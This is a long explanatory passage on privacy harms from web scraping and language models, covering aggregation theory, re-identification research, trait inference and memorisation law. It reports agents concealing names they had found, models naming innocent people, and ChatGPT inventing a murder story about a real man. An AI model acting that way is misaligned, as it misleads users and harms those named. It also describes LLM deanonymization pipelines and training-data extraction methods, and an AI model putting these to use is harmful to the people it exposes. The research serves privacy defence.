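Solove has long argued that courts rely too much on a "secrecy paradigm", in which information stops being private once it is exposed to the public. His taxonomy instead lists sixteen privacy problems in four groups: collection, processing, dissemination and invasion. Aggregation is a processing problem that, he argues, can reveal facts people did not expect anyone to learn when they gave out the original information. Ruth's case also involves identification, because the nickname is linked to a name, and secondary use, because she wrote the résumé to find work.

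The taxonomy does not show how serious any of this is. The law scholars María Angel and Ryan Calo object that it can include "whatever information-based harm the right people are talking about". Solove (2026), in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, replies that policymakers do more damage by defining privacy too narrowly, and that the label matters less than the problem. This is a fair defence of including aggregation, but plenty of aggregation is harmless. The Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* mentions Amazon combining a customer's purchases to recommend products.

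The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps distinguish the cases. It holds that information should move according to the norms of the setting it came from. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that public surveillance can violate privacy by breaking those norms. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) explains that some norms govern what is appropriate to reveal, so a patient discusses her body with a doctor but not her salary. Norms of distribution govern who may pass the information to whom. The club newsletter respects both kinds of norm when it reaches other rowers. If an insurer's software collects it, the same sentence has moved into a setting with different norms, even though the page was never secret.

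Contextual integrity is hard to apply to the photograph. Nissenbaum (2019) observes in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that bare GPS coordinates appear to have no meaning and so fall outside the theory's norms. They start to matter when someone puts them on a map beside a name. Norms on the web are also unsettled. Many site owners welcome a search engine's crawler but resent an AI developer's, and the people on their pages may never have thought about either.

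Another dispute is whether a file harms anyone before it is used. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people whom a credit agency had wrongly flagged as potential terrorists could not sue if the agency had not sent their reports to anyone. Solove and the law professor Danielle Citron think the Court ignored the distress of being labelled that way and the risk that people will lose loans or jobs because of the errors. Most people in a scraped dataset have similarly lost some protection but cannot yet point to a decision made against them.

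### Documented uses and feared ones

The evidence that people use joined or scraped data in harmful ways varies a good deal:

- **Stalkers (documented, but not from scraping).** A joined file can show where someone lives and when she will be alone. *A Privacy Taxonomy by Daniel Solove* (2018), a blog post of extracts, includes two murders in which the killers obtained information about their victims, Rebecca Schaeffer from a motor-vehicle record and Amy Boyer from a database company.
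- **Employers (collection documented, harm feared).** The analytics company hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles and marketed "people analytics" to businesses. This shows that companies sell such analysis, but not that anyone lost a job because of it.
- **Insurers (feared).** The Dutch data protection authority has said that insurers may not scrape public social media profiles to decide whether to cover someone. A prohibition shows that a regulator took the possibility seriously, not that an insurer did it.
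- **Police (documented).** Police forces in many countries have used Clearview AI's search engine, which the company built from billions of scraped photographs.

These examples show what people do with searchable collections. None involves a general-purpose language model, so they are better evidence about scraping in general than about AI training.

### The case in "The Great Scrape"

In *The Great Scrape* (2025), Solove and Hartzog make the fullest case that scraping conflicts with privacy law. They argue that it breaks eight of the Fair Information Practice Principles, which date from the 1970s and which privacy laws around the world draw on.

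| Principle | What it requires | Solove and Hartzog's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Use data in ways people would reasonably expect | Scraping is hidden and exposes people to fraud and profiling |
| Individual control | Let people see, correct and delete their data | Deleting the original leaves copies with unknown scrapers |
| Transparency | Tell people what is collected and why | Scrapers give no notice |
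| Consent | Ask people, or let them refuse | Scrapers generally do neither |
| Purpose limits | State a purpose first and keep to it | Scrapers collect for unspecified purposes |
| Data minimisation | Collect and keep only what is necessary | Scrapers take data indiscriminately and set no time limit |
| Onward transfer | Bind later recipients by contract | Scrapers take the data without a contract |
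| Data security | Prevent unauthorised access | Any scraper can take the data |

The list is less damning than its length suggests, because several of the failures have the same cause: the scraper has no relationship with the people in the data. Solove and Hartzog also go too far when they write that no aspect of scraping is consistent with the principles. A researcher who scrapes one council's planning notices for a stated study, then deletes the names, has respected at least purpose limits and minimisation.

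They also object that "publicly available" has no single meaning. It can describe how widely known or accessible something is, or refer to an official designation, as with court records. It can also mean "not private", in which case a scraper who uses it as a defence assumes what they need to prove. They propose treating scraping as surveillance, which the sociologist David Lyon defines as focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details to influence, manage, protect or direct people. That definition fits the scraping of social media profiles well but fits CommonPool poorly, since its curators were not looking for people.

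Even so, Solove and Hartzog do not want a ban. An investigative reporter who scrapes a website breaks many of the same eight principles as a data broker, so the principles alone cannot separate them. Their proposal is to allow mass scraping of personal data only when it serves the public interest. A scraper would need a justification beforehand, and four requirements would apply:

1. The scraping must not create an unreasonable risk of harm to individuals, disadvantaged groups or society.
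2. Its benefits to them must outweigh the risks, and must be at least in proportion to the scraper's own gain.
3. The process for deciding which uses are legitimate must be fair, open and representative.
4. Scraped data must keep the ordinary protections of privacy law, except where these unreasonably conflict with other public-interest goals.

Scrapers could still make a profit, but convenience or a more efficient workplace would not be enough to justify scraping. A newspaper comparing landlords' eviction records would probably pass the test, while a company selling profiles of private individuals would probably fail. The most important case, a general-purpose AI model, is much harder to judge. The test requires specific benefits backed by evidence, but the model's benefits, though possibly large, are spread over uses that nobody can list when the scraping happens. Solove and Hartzog would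 permit some scraping whose future effects are uncertain, provided someone acts when harm appears, so the decision about such models is left to whoever applies the test.

Letting officials make that judgement is also risky, because some of the most valuable scraping is done to investigate governments. Solove and Hartzog suggest exempting journalists and academics, which would help, but someone would still have to decide who counts as a journalist.

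### The case for open access

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, argues that scraping is just automated browsing, because it records information a visitor could copy by hand. On this view, Ruth chose to make her greenhouse public, and a rule that lets people read a page but not collect it interferes with the ordinary use of public information. Such a rule would also restrict people with little power. A tenants' group may depend on free, searchable records to check a large landlord, who can already pay an investigator to check a tenant.

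An essay published by Brookings, a Washington research institute, questions whether "privacy" is the right word for this harm. It argues that most of the records in such a "mosaic" are trivial and that people disclosed them willingly or created them in public. But it accepts that the records can be sensitive when combined, so the harm would remain even if it were called something else.

Scraping has public benefits beyond web search and archives. The journalist Julia Angwin argues that reporters need large quantities of public data to investigate technology platforms. Solove and Hartzog argue that a ban would favour companies such as Amazon and Google, which already hold huge amounts of their users' data, over smaller competitors. If only some countries banned scraping, models could become skewed towards people in the countries that still allowed it.

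They answer the browsing argument by saying that scale changes the nature of the activity, because nobody could have built Clearview's database by hand. They also cite studies in which people who wanted to share things on social media were reluctant to let others download them. This is evidence of what people expect, but it doesn't settle what they are entitled to. Scale doesn't settle that either, since search engines are also useful because of their scale. It matters more whether someone organises the material around individuals, and who can then look them up.

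### Does training a model join the facts?

A people-search company deliberately links Ruth's address and diagnosis in one entry, and returns both when a customer types her name. Training a language model involves no such step. The developer's software adjusts the model's numerical settings to improve its predictions of text, and it may process Ruth's four pages far apart, among billions of others. Training doesn't require the model to connect the nickname to the newsletter, or to retain either.

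The training dataset is closer to the FBI's files, because it puts scattered material in one place. It doesn't summarize each person, but a search tool can partly make up for that. LAION's creators offered one that let people search LAION-5B's images by text, partly so they could find and report their own pictures. Hong and colleagues point out that someone could use the same tool to gather information about others. The search website is no longer accessible, but anyone can still run the code. The aggregation argument therefore applies more directly to a published dataset than to a model trained on it.

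A model can also do the investigator's work. If someone gives it Ruth's four pages, or connects it to a search engine that finds them, it may infer in seconds that the treasurer and the forum poster are probably the same person. This removes the effort that protected her, even if her pages were never in the model's training data. Deleting her data from every training set would not prevent this while the pages stayed online.

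## How easily can people be re-identified from what they wrote?

Re-identification means linking pseudonymous or supposedly anonymous data back to a named person. Ruth Hallam could be identified mainly from one detail, her role as treasurer of her town's rowing club, because the club has only one. Most people who post under a nickname reveal nothing so specific. They mention a city, a trade, a child's age or a favourite team, and each of these fits thousands of people. Their anonymity depends on how few people match all the details together, and on how much time and money it takes to combine them.

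### Why a few facts single people out

The United States has about 33,000 ZIP code areas. There are roughly 29,200 possible dates of birth for living people (80 years of 365 days), and the census records two sexes. Multiplying these gives about 1.9 billion combinations for some 340 million people. If people were distributed among the combinations at random, each person would have a chance of e^(−340/1,927), or about 84%, of sharing theirs with no one else.

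The true share is lower because postcodes vary in size and most people live in the larger ones. John D. Cook, who writes a mathematics blog, considers a postcode with 25,000 residents. There are 56,940 possible combinations of sex and birth date over 78 years of birthdays, and about 64% of the residents would have a combination that no one else in the postcode has.

The best-known estimate is higher. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, calculated from the 1990 census that postcode, sex and full date of birth probably made 87% of Americans unique (216 million of 248 million). Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, found only 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not fully explain the gap without more detail on Sweeney's method, but suspected that it arose partly because the 1990 census did not tabulate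 its complete results by postcode. Golle's estimate is safer to cite because Golle describes the method in full and Cook's rough arithmetic gives nearly the same answer.

Less precise facts protect people well. Golle found that 0.2% of Americans had a unique combination of sex, postcode and birth year when the full date of birth was left out, and that a typical person under 50 shared that combination with about 200 people.

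To name someone whose combination of facts is unique, an attacker still needs a list that puts names beside the same facts. Sweeney bought one such list, the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20, at a time when many states were distributing hospital records that contained all three facts. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports a later test on volunteers who had given their DNA to a research project. Sweeney put names to 241 of the 579 volunteers who had supplied all three facts (42%), and the project confirmed 97% of the names, allowing for nicknames. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* calls this work important but denies that it is an indictment of de-identification. Golle's figures partly support that reply, because publishing birth years instead of birth dates would have defeated this particular attack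 for almost everyone.

### From film ratings to ordinary prose

Habits can identify people too. After Netflix released film ratings without names, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of them to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method gave extra weight to rarely rated films, tolerated small errors in scores and dates, and made a guess only when the best match scored clearly higher than the second best. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four records of where and when a person was could single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. Luc Rocher and colleagues estimated in 2019 that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans. In 2025 they published a model that predicts how the accuracy of identification methods changes as the population grows.

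All this took an expert and, usually, data already arranged in a table. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether AI agents, meaning language models that can use tools such as a web search, could re-identify people by following plain instructions. They gave an agent the records of 1,000 Netflix users and two slightly falsified ratings from one of them. GPT-5 picked the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the hand-built method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With four ratings, both agents did slightly better than the hand-built method (95% and 97%, against at most 92%), and with eight, every method scored 97% or more. The agents' advantage in accuracy was therefore large only for GPT-5 with two ratings, but it matters more that nobody had to design an algorithm.

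Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 40 of the search histories that AOL released without names in 2006. For ten of them, it proposed identities that the researchers could corroborate, which linked a name to every search in those histories, including any about illness or debt. The researchers had chosen histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests, so the typical searcher would be harder to identify.

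### The experiments of Lermen and colleagues

Forum posts are messier than ratings, and they are what scrapers mostly collect. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built an attack that works on them directly. It has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads a person's posts and condenses them into a profile of places, work, interests and other lasting traits.
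2. **Search.** Software converts each profile into a string of numbers, so that similar profiles lie close together, and retrieves the nearest candidates.
3. **Reason.** A more capable model compares the shortlisted candidates with the target and picks the likeliest.
4. **Calibrate.** The system scores its confidence in each match, and the attacker discards everything below a chosen threshold.

A stricter threshold raises precision (the share of guesses that are right) but lowers recall (the share of findable people the attack names correctly).

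To measure either, researchers need to know who the targets are, which pseudonymous users conceal. Lermen and colleagues therefore used two kinds of accounts whose matches they already knew. They found users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They then had a model strip out names, links and handles, and tested whether the attack could restore the connection. They also split individual Reddit users' histories in two and treated the halves as separate accounts.

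| Task | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit user's earlier comments to later ones | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |
| Reddit film fans across communities | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |

The first row overstates the new method's advantage because the older method is adapted from the Netflix attack, which was designed for film ratings. To apply it to careers, the researchers reduced each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages. Comparing the stages of the new attack is more informative. Search alone reached 4.4% recall at 99% precision, so most of the 45.1% came from the reasoning model.

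That figure is also unstable. It comes from about 445 correct matches and only four or five wrong ones among 987 targets, so a couple more mistakes would move the threshold a lot. Elsewhere the paper gives 33.0% for the same number of candidates at the same precision. The results at 90% precision are more stable.

The film fans were hard to match partly because of how the test was designed. Their profiles contained only opinions on films, and for nearly half of the fans, the two halves of the profile had only one title in common. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people with one shared title and 48.1% for those with ten or more. People who write at length about their work and their town give an attacker much more information to match on.

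In a simpler test, Lermen and colleagues gave an agent with web access descriptions of people and asked it to identify them. Among 338 Hacker News users, it named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, which is 90% precision, and declined to answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so the 100,000 investigations that would have taken 200 working years in Ruth's example would cost $100,000 to $400,000. On Reddit, the agent identified 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people from a careers forum, whose comments often didn't mention an employer or a project.

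One test involved people who had expected anonymity. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists, after removing identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists who had talked about past research. They judged that it named nine correctly and two wrongly, but had no list of correct answers to check against.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) later examined all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They used a small, inexpensive model, so a stronger one would probably find more. Still, 3.4% is a better guide than nine in 33 to how exposed ordinary interviewees are, because few of them have published research that a search engine can find.

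### Why the test users were easier than most

People who put a LinkedIn address on their forum profile have little reason to be guarded in their comments, whereas someone with something to hide may leave out their employer, alter a detail or keep a separate account for the sensitive subject. Two halves of one account also resemble each other more than a person's public and secret accounts do. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and argue that recall may be lower in the real world but that wrong guesses should be no more frequent.

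Even if that is right, precision can still fall sharply in a real attack. In the tests summarised in the table, every target had a true match among the candidates. A real attacker often searches for people who are not among the candidates, and each of those searches can only return a wrong name or no answer.

Suppose an attack has 55% recall and 90% precision when everyone is findable. Out of 1,000 targets, it names 550 correctly and about 61 wrongly. If only 100 of the 1,000 are findable and the attack still names 6.1% of all targets wrongly, it names 55 correctly and 61 wrongly. Precision falls to about 47%, even though recall among findable people and the rate of wrong names haven't changed.

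Lermen and colleagues give the general formula. Let π be the share of targets who are findable, T the share of those whom the attack names correctly, W the share of those whom it names wrongly, and F the share of unfindable targets to whom it attaches any name at all. Then

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F).

As π shrinks, the last term dominates. An attacker can respond by raising the confidence threshold, which lowers F but also reduces recall. Lermen and colleagues tested this by adding 5,000 Reddit users who had no match among the candidates. They report that the attack achieves at least 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 is findable.

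The experiment is too small to establish that. At such a low base rate, 90% precision allows about one wrong name per million unfindable targets. A test with 5,000 unfindable targets can meet that standard only if it produces no wrong names. Even zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate as high as three in 5,000, which would put precision below 2%. At that error rate, the result is secure only if about 6% or more of the targets are findable.

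How much this protects people depends on the attacker. A stalker with one target and three candidate names can check each by hand. A company or police force that runs the attack on a whole forum and acts on the output will hurt many people who never posted there. Wen and Li found that when an agent's search had turned up the right name but the agent settled on another answer, it named a specific innocent person in 81.6% of cases.

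### Naming an author from a single text

The attacks so far need a search engine or a list of candidates. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, showed each model one text and asked who wrote it, without providing either.

Their most striking test used some 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. A Chinese news report on the study, 一水 (2026), *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, gives the results for other models: 48.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 37.7% for Gemini 4 Argon, 22.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On 398 private reviews from other conferences, Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 56%.

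Fable 5.2 also identified the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. The comments were newer than its training data, so it could not have seen them in training. Linking an unsigned text to an account exposes everything else the account has posted, even if it doesn't reveal the person's legal name. An attacker can also tell which answers to trust, since Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it reported confidence of 25% or more.

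These results depend on how much of a person's writing the model was trained on. Opus 5.5 identified 92% of stories by authors it rated itself as knowing well, 20% of those by authors it rated as moderately familiar, and none of 91 stories by unknown authors. ICML reviewers are easy to identify because most of them publish papers on the subjects they review. The results therefore apply to people who have written a lot in public, and are little evidence of danger to someone who posts occasionally.

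Scraping for AI training adds to prolific writers' exposure, though, because each additional page of their writing in a training set makes their unsigned work easier to attribute. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting the pages does not affect models that already exist. Wen and Li found that models anyone can download contained the same kind of information. Without web search, three of them identified 15% to 28% of the people behind 822 test interviews.

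### Guessing age, place and income

A landlord or an advertiser may not need a person's name to use what their writing reveals. In 2024 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer traits such as location, occupation and income from people's comments. According to *SPARC* (2026), a later paper on inferring traits from speech, they tested the models on 520 real Reddit profiles that human annotators had labelled for eight traits. The models' scores therefore partly measure agreement with careful human readers, who can also be wrong.

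*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives an example of a comment that states neither the writer's city nor their age but lets a reader infer both. The writer complains about traffic at the "Industrial Area" roundabout, mentions a crowded mall before Maghrib (the sunset prayer) and the price of karak tea, and recalls coming home from school to watch the opening of the Asian Games in 2010. The Industrial Area is a district in Doha, and someone who was at school in 2010 is now probably around 28 to 33.

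Newer systems do this in bulk. Lermen and colleagues cite AutoProfiler, a group of cooperating agents whose developers report 85% to 92% accuracy at extracting sensitive traits from pseudonymous accounts. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested whether models could guess people's traits from the advertisements they had been shown, which reveal less than their own words. The best model chose the right age bracket for 41% of people, compared with 21% for always choosing the most common one. Income seems to be harder to infer, as both models and human judges struggled with it.

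The broadest recent test is *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, which researchers at ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and the AI evaluator METR released on 1 December 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 describes it in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026). With the consent of about 140 volunteers, an agent compiled a file on each of them, averaging 12,800 words and 12 photographs, for around $100. In a separate comparison, $16 of computing matched what a professional investigator found for nearly $300.

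The 89 volunteers who read their whole file rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them. In one case, the agent worked out from the dates of two relationships that they overlapped, exposing an affair the volunteer believed was well hidden. The volunteers rated files about themselves, though only they could have confirmed a secret like that one. The 50 or so who did not finish reading may have felt differently.

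### How well defences work

The usual defence is to remove names and other identifiers before publishing a text, but this leaves landmarks and turns of phrase that a model can use to identify the writer. *Beyond PII* (2025) found the same weakness in tools meant to remove personal information from what people type to chatbots. Wen and Li measured how much each kind of editing helps by testing six defences on 143 interviews that at least one model had already identified. These came from a set of 822 interviews they had generated from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so they knew the correct answer for each one.

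| Defence | Identified, average of 12 model set-ups | Identified by the most successful set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask names, places and organisations | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Paraphrase the riskiest passages | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Mask names, then paraphrase everything | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Delete the riskiest passages | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |
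| Instruct the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% | 58.0% |

The starting rates are high because of how Wen and Li chose the 143. Across all 822 interviews, the best set-ups identified about 48%, and even that rate comes from people who had voluntarily posted about their lives online. The differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves. Masking names barely reduced the strongest models' success, while targeting the revealing passages cut it by more than a third. False details worked about as well, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors, and researchers who need accurate interviews cannot use this method.

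The instruction in the last row has the lowest average, but an attacker would leave it out. It is more useful against accidental identification. When Ko and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 an ordinary analysis task that did not ask for anyone's identity, the model identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. An agent that withholds a name may also have already found it. In Wen and Li's test, 37% of the responses that withheld the name came from agents that had retrieved it.

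Desai and colleagues report that AI rewriting only partially hides a text's author. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether an AI company could link anonymous chatbot conversations to known users, and found that rewriting tools made a negligible difference. The attack linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of people who used the chatbot for programming, but for only about 10% of general users, and at a loose setting that allows one in ten pairings to be wrong.

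People have been harder to identify from some anonymised text. Lermen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the best language models of the time struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. That result may not apply to current models.

AI companies could refuse or monitor requests to re-identify people. Lermen and colleagues doubt that this would stop a determined attacker, because each stage of their method looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refuse to name an author. Two of the five most accurate set-ups in Wen and Li's main test used models that anyone can download and run privately, where no company can refuse the request.

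## What do trained models retain and reveal about people?

When Claude Fable 5.2 named anonymous peer reviewers without a search engine, it could draw only on what training had left in the model. Training can leave anything from a loose association between a name and a way of writing to an exact telephone number. Most tests look for exact strings, because researchers can check those against the training data. The results have legal as well as practical importance, because if a model contains personal data, European law may let people demand that the data be deleted from the model as well as from the dataset.

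### How a model comes to store text

Training adjusts a model's parameters (its numerical settings, also called weights) to predict the next token. Most of what improves these predictions is general, such as grammar or the usual layout of a letter. But suppose a page gives Ruth Hallam's telephone number, and the area code can be inferred from her town but the last six digits cannot be inferred from anything. A model that relies only on general patterns gives each of those digits a probability of about 1/10, so it gets all six right about once in a million attempts. It can do better only by encoding something about that particular number. If training raises the probability of each digit to 0.9, the model will complete the number correctly about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

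Repetition increases memorisation because each copy of a page pushes the model's parameters in the same direction. Larger models tend to retain more because they have more parameters available for details that help with only one passage. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues linked memorisation to both factors in 2021, when they extracted training text, including personal information, from OpenAI's GPT-2. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output training text word for word, using attack strings that *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes as simple and repetitive.

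A model that reliably reproduces an unusual string must have memorized it, because it could not have guessed it. But a model is unlikely to have memorized a string that appeared only once in its training data. The most exposed personal details are therefore probably those that are both unusual and widely copied, like the phone number in an email signature. However, *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examined models that had received extra training on a smaller dataset, and found that repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in which personal details the models revealed.

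A model can also reveal a person's email address because other people posted similar ones. When several people share a first name, the model may output one person's address and not another's. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) attributes this largely to overlaps with text that the model trained on later. A simple classifier used those overlaps and counts of surnames and email domains to identify which addresses the model output, with 94% precision and 87% recall.

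### What the three tests measure

**Memorisation.** A model has memorised a training sequence if it gives that sequence an unusually high probability compared with similar text it never trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn this into a test. They score the candidate sequence and N comparable sequences from outside the training data, then calculate

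p = (1 + number of comparison sequences that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If none of 999 comparison sequences scores as high as the candidate, p is 0.001. The researchers claim memorisation only if p is no higher than a limit they set beforehand. A positive result shows that the model encodes text written by or about a person, but not that anyone could extract it.

**Extraction** means getting a model to output a memorised sequence. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. Cooper and colleagues call a sequence extractable only if it would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, so a sequence with a 1% chance per attempt needs about 300 attempts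 to reach 95%. A model can memorise much more text than can be extracted from it. By their measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

In a **membership inference** attack, someone who already has a record guesses whether a model was trained on it, usually from how confidently the model predicts it. A correct guess reveals only that the record was in the training data, so the harm depends on the dataset. If a hospital trained a model only on its HIV patients, membership would reveal a diagnosis. Membership in Common Crawl reveals little about the author of a public page, though it could help her prove that a developer used the page.

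Membership inference also works poorly on large language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 with up to a billion parameters and ran one of the strongest known attacks on them. In practical settings, the attack scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

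### How much personal information comes out

Subramani and colleagues, who counted contact details in the Pile, made the most direct measurement, using 483 items they had confirmed by hand. They gave the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each item. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, completed 66 items exactly (13.6%), while the smallest, with 160 million, completed 13. Luo and colleagues ran a larger test, covering 32 languages, on mGPT, a family of multilingual models trained on a public web corpus (*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, 2026).

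| Test | Model | Prompt | Email addresses reproduced | Telephone numbers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 80 preceding tokens | 19.6% (42 of 214) | 4.2% (6 of 142) |
| Luo and colleagues | mGPT, 13 billion parameters | 100 preceding tokens | 1.08% | 0.23% |
| Luo and colleagues | mGPT, 13 billion parameters | Question naming the owner | 0.06% | Under 0.01% |

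Sampling explains part of the difference between 19.6% and 1.08%. Subramani and colleagues sampled from all detections in the Pile, so an address that occurs a thousand times was a thousand times as likely to be drawn as one that occurs once, and it was also more likely to be memorised. Their figure therefore describes occurrences of addresses rather than people. The Pile's emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, repeat the same staff addresses many times.

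Both tests that gave the model the preceding text assume that the attacker already has most of the document. An attack without that advantage can still work on heavily repeated data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* describes prompting GPT-J-6B, another model trained on the Enron emails, 5,000 times with only a blank email header. On average, the replies contained 374 different addresses from the training data. Luo and colleagues asked mGPT for lists of personal email addresses, collected 640,000 replies, and found only 140 real addresses, some of which were generic "info@" ones.

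Luo and colleagues argue that even the low rates in the table overstate memorisation, because the prompt often contains much of the answer. They measured how much of each email address or number already appeared in the prompt. The average overlap was 90% for the addresses that the 13-billion-parameter model reproduced and 50% for the rest. The model reproduced almost nothing when the overlap was below half. Many of the telephone numbers it got right followed a fax number that differed by one or two digits. When the prompt contained only the owner's name, 143 of the 172 correct addresses were at Gmail, and most followed an obvious pattern such as first name, full stop, surname. The model could also complete addresses that had never been in its training data if the clues were strong enough.

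This is good evidence that a correct address need not be a memorised one, but the test undercounts memorisation because it discards every address that resembles its owner's name, including those the model did memorise. Cooper and colleagues' comparison with unseen text avoids that problem. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on, compared with a matched rate of 1.84% for unseen text, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

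Email addresses are short, so Subramani and colleagues' 19.6% figure probably includes some guesses too. Their results for telephone numbers are harder to attribute to guessing, because the ten digits are arbitrary, but there were only six successes.

None of these tests of contact details covers a current commercial model. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) comes closest in model size, with 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters. For 200 people, Staufer compared the probability each model gave to a true fact, such as the person's birthplace, with those it gave to false alternatives. The models had stronger associations for people with a larger presence on the web, and larger models had more of these associations. This suggests a lower risk for someone who appears on a handful of pages than for a public figure.

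### True facts, inferences and falsehoods

A chatbot's answer about a person can harm them in three ways. It may repeat a true fact from the training data. It may state something that does not appear on any page, such as the diagnosis someone could infer from Ruth's four pages. Or it may be false. The model produces all three by predicting likely words, and the reader usually cannot tell them apart.

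The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that ChatGPT, when asked who Arve Hjalmar Holmen was, falsely answered that the Norwegian man had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. But the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, according to The Decoder. These accurate details made the false story more believable, and it's unclear where ChatGPT got them.

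In March 2025 the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority, and Holmen demanded a fine for OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. A Neowin journalist asked the same question for *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* and got a neutral answer about people with similar names. Noyb objects that the model may still contain the false information. The authority does not appear to have published a decision.

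Deleting pages about Holmen from the training data might not have prevented the false claim that he was a murderer, because presumably none of them contained it. Extraction tests would also miss the claim, because they count only outputs that match the training data. A remedy for it has to address the system's output about him.

### Does a model contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, gave the clearest "no" in July 2024. The HmbBfDI's *Discussion Paper* (2024) takes three positions:

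1. Storing a language model is not processing personal data, because the model contains none.
2. People's data protection rights therefore cannot apply to the model itself.
3. Training on personal data must comply with the GDPR, but a violation during training does not make it unlawful to use the model in an AI system.

The authority reasoned that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals", as quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024). That is plausible for most training text, which nobody can recover from the parameters, but much less so for a telephone number that the model reliably produces after its owner's name. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) adds that memorised text is in a model whether or not anyone can extract it or prove it is there. The same paper cites estimates,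 varied enough to support either side, that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

Five months later, the EDPB rejected Hamburg's general rule in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024). The board reasons that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though the parameters look nothing like the original text. A model trained on personal data is therefore not always anonymous, and regulators must assess each one. The board always treats some models as personal data, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. For any other model to count as anonymous, there must be no more than a negligible chance, for every person in the training data, that someone using reasonably likely means could get that person's data out, whether by attacking the model itself or by asking it questions.

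Because the test covers "every person", a model that exposes one private individual's number fails it, even if billions of other details are safe. The test also makes the gap between memorised and extractable text legally important, because data that would take longer than the age of the universe to sample is arguably not obtainable by reasonable means. However, Cooper and colleagues note that another technique has extracted some low-probability sequences with roughly the computation needed for 20 samples. A model that passes today could fail once such a method becomes ordinary.

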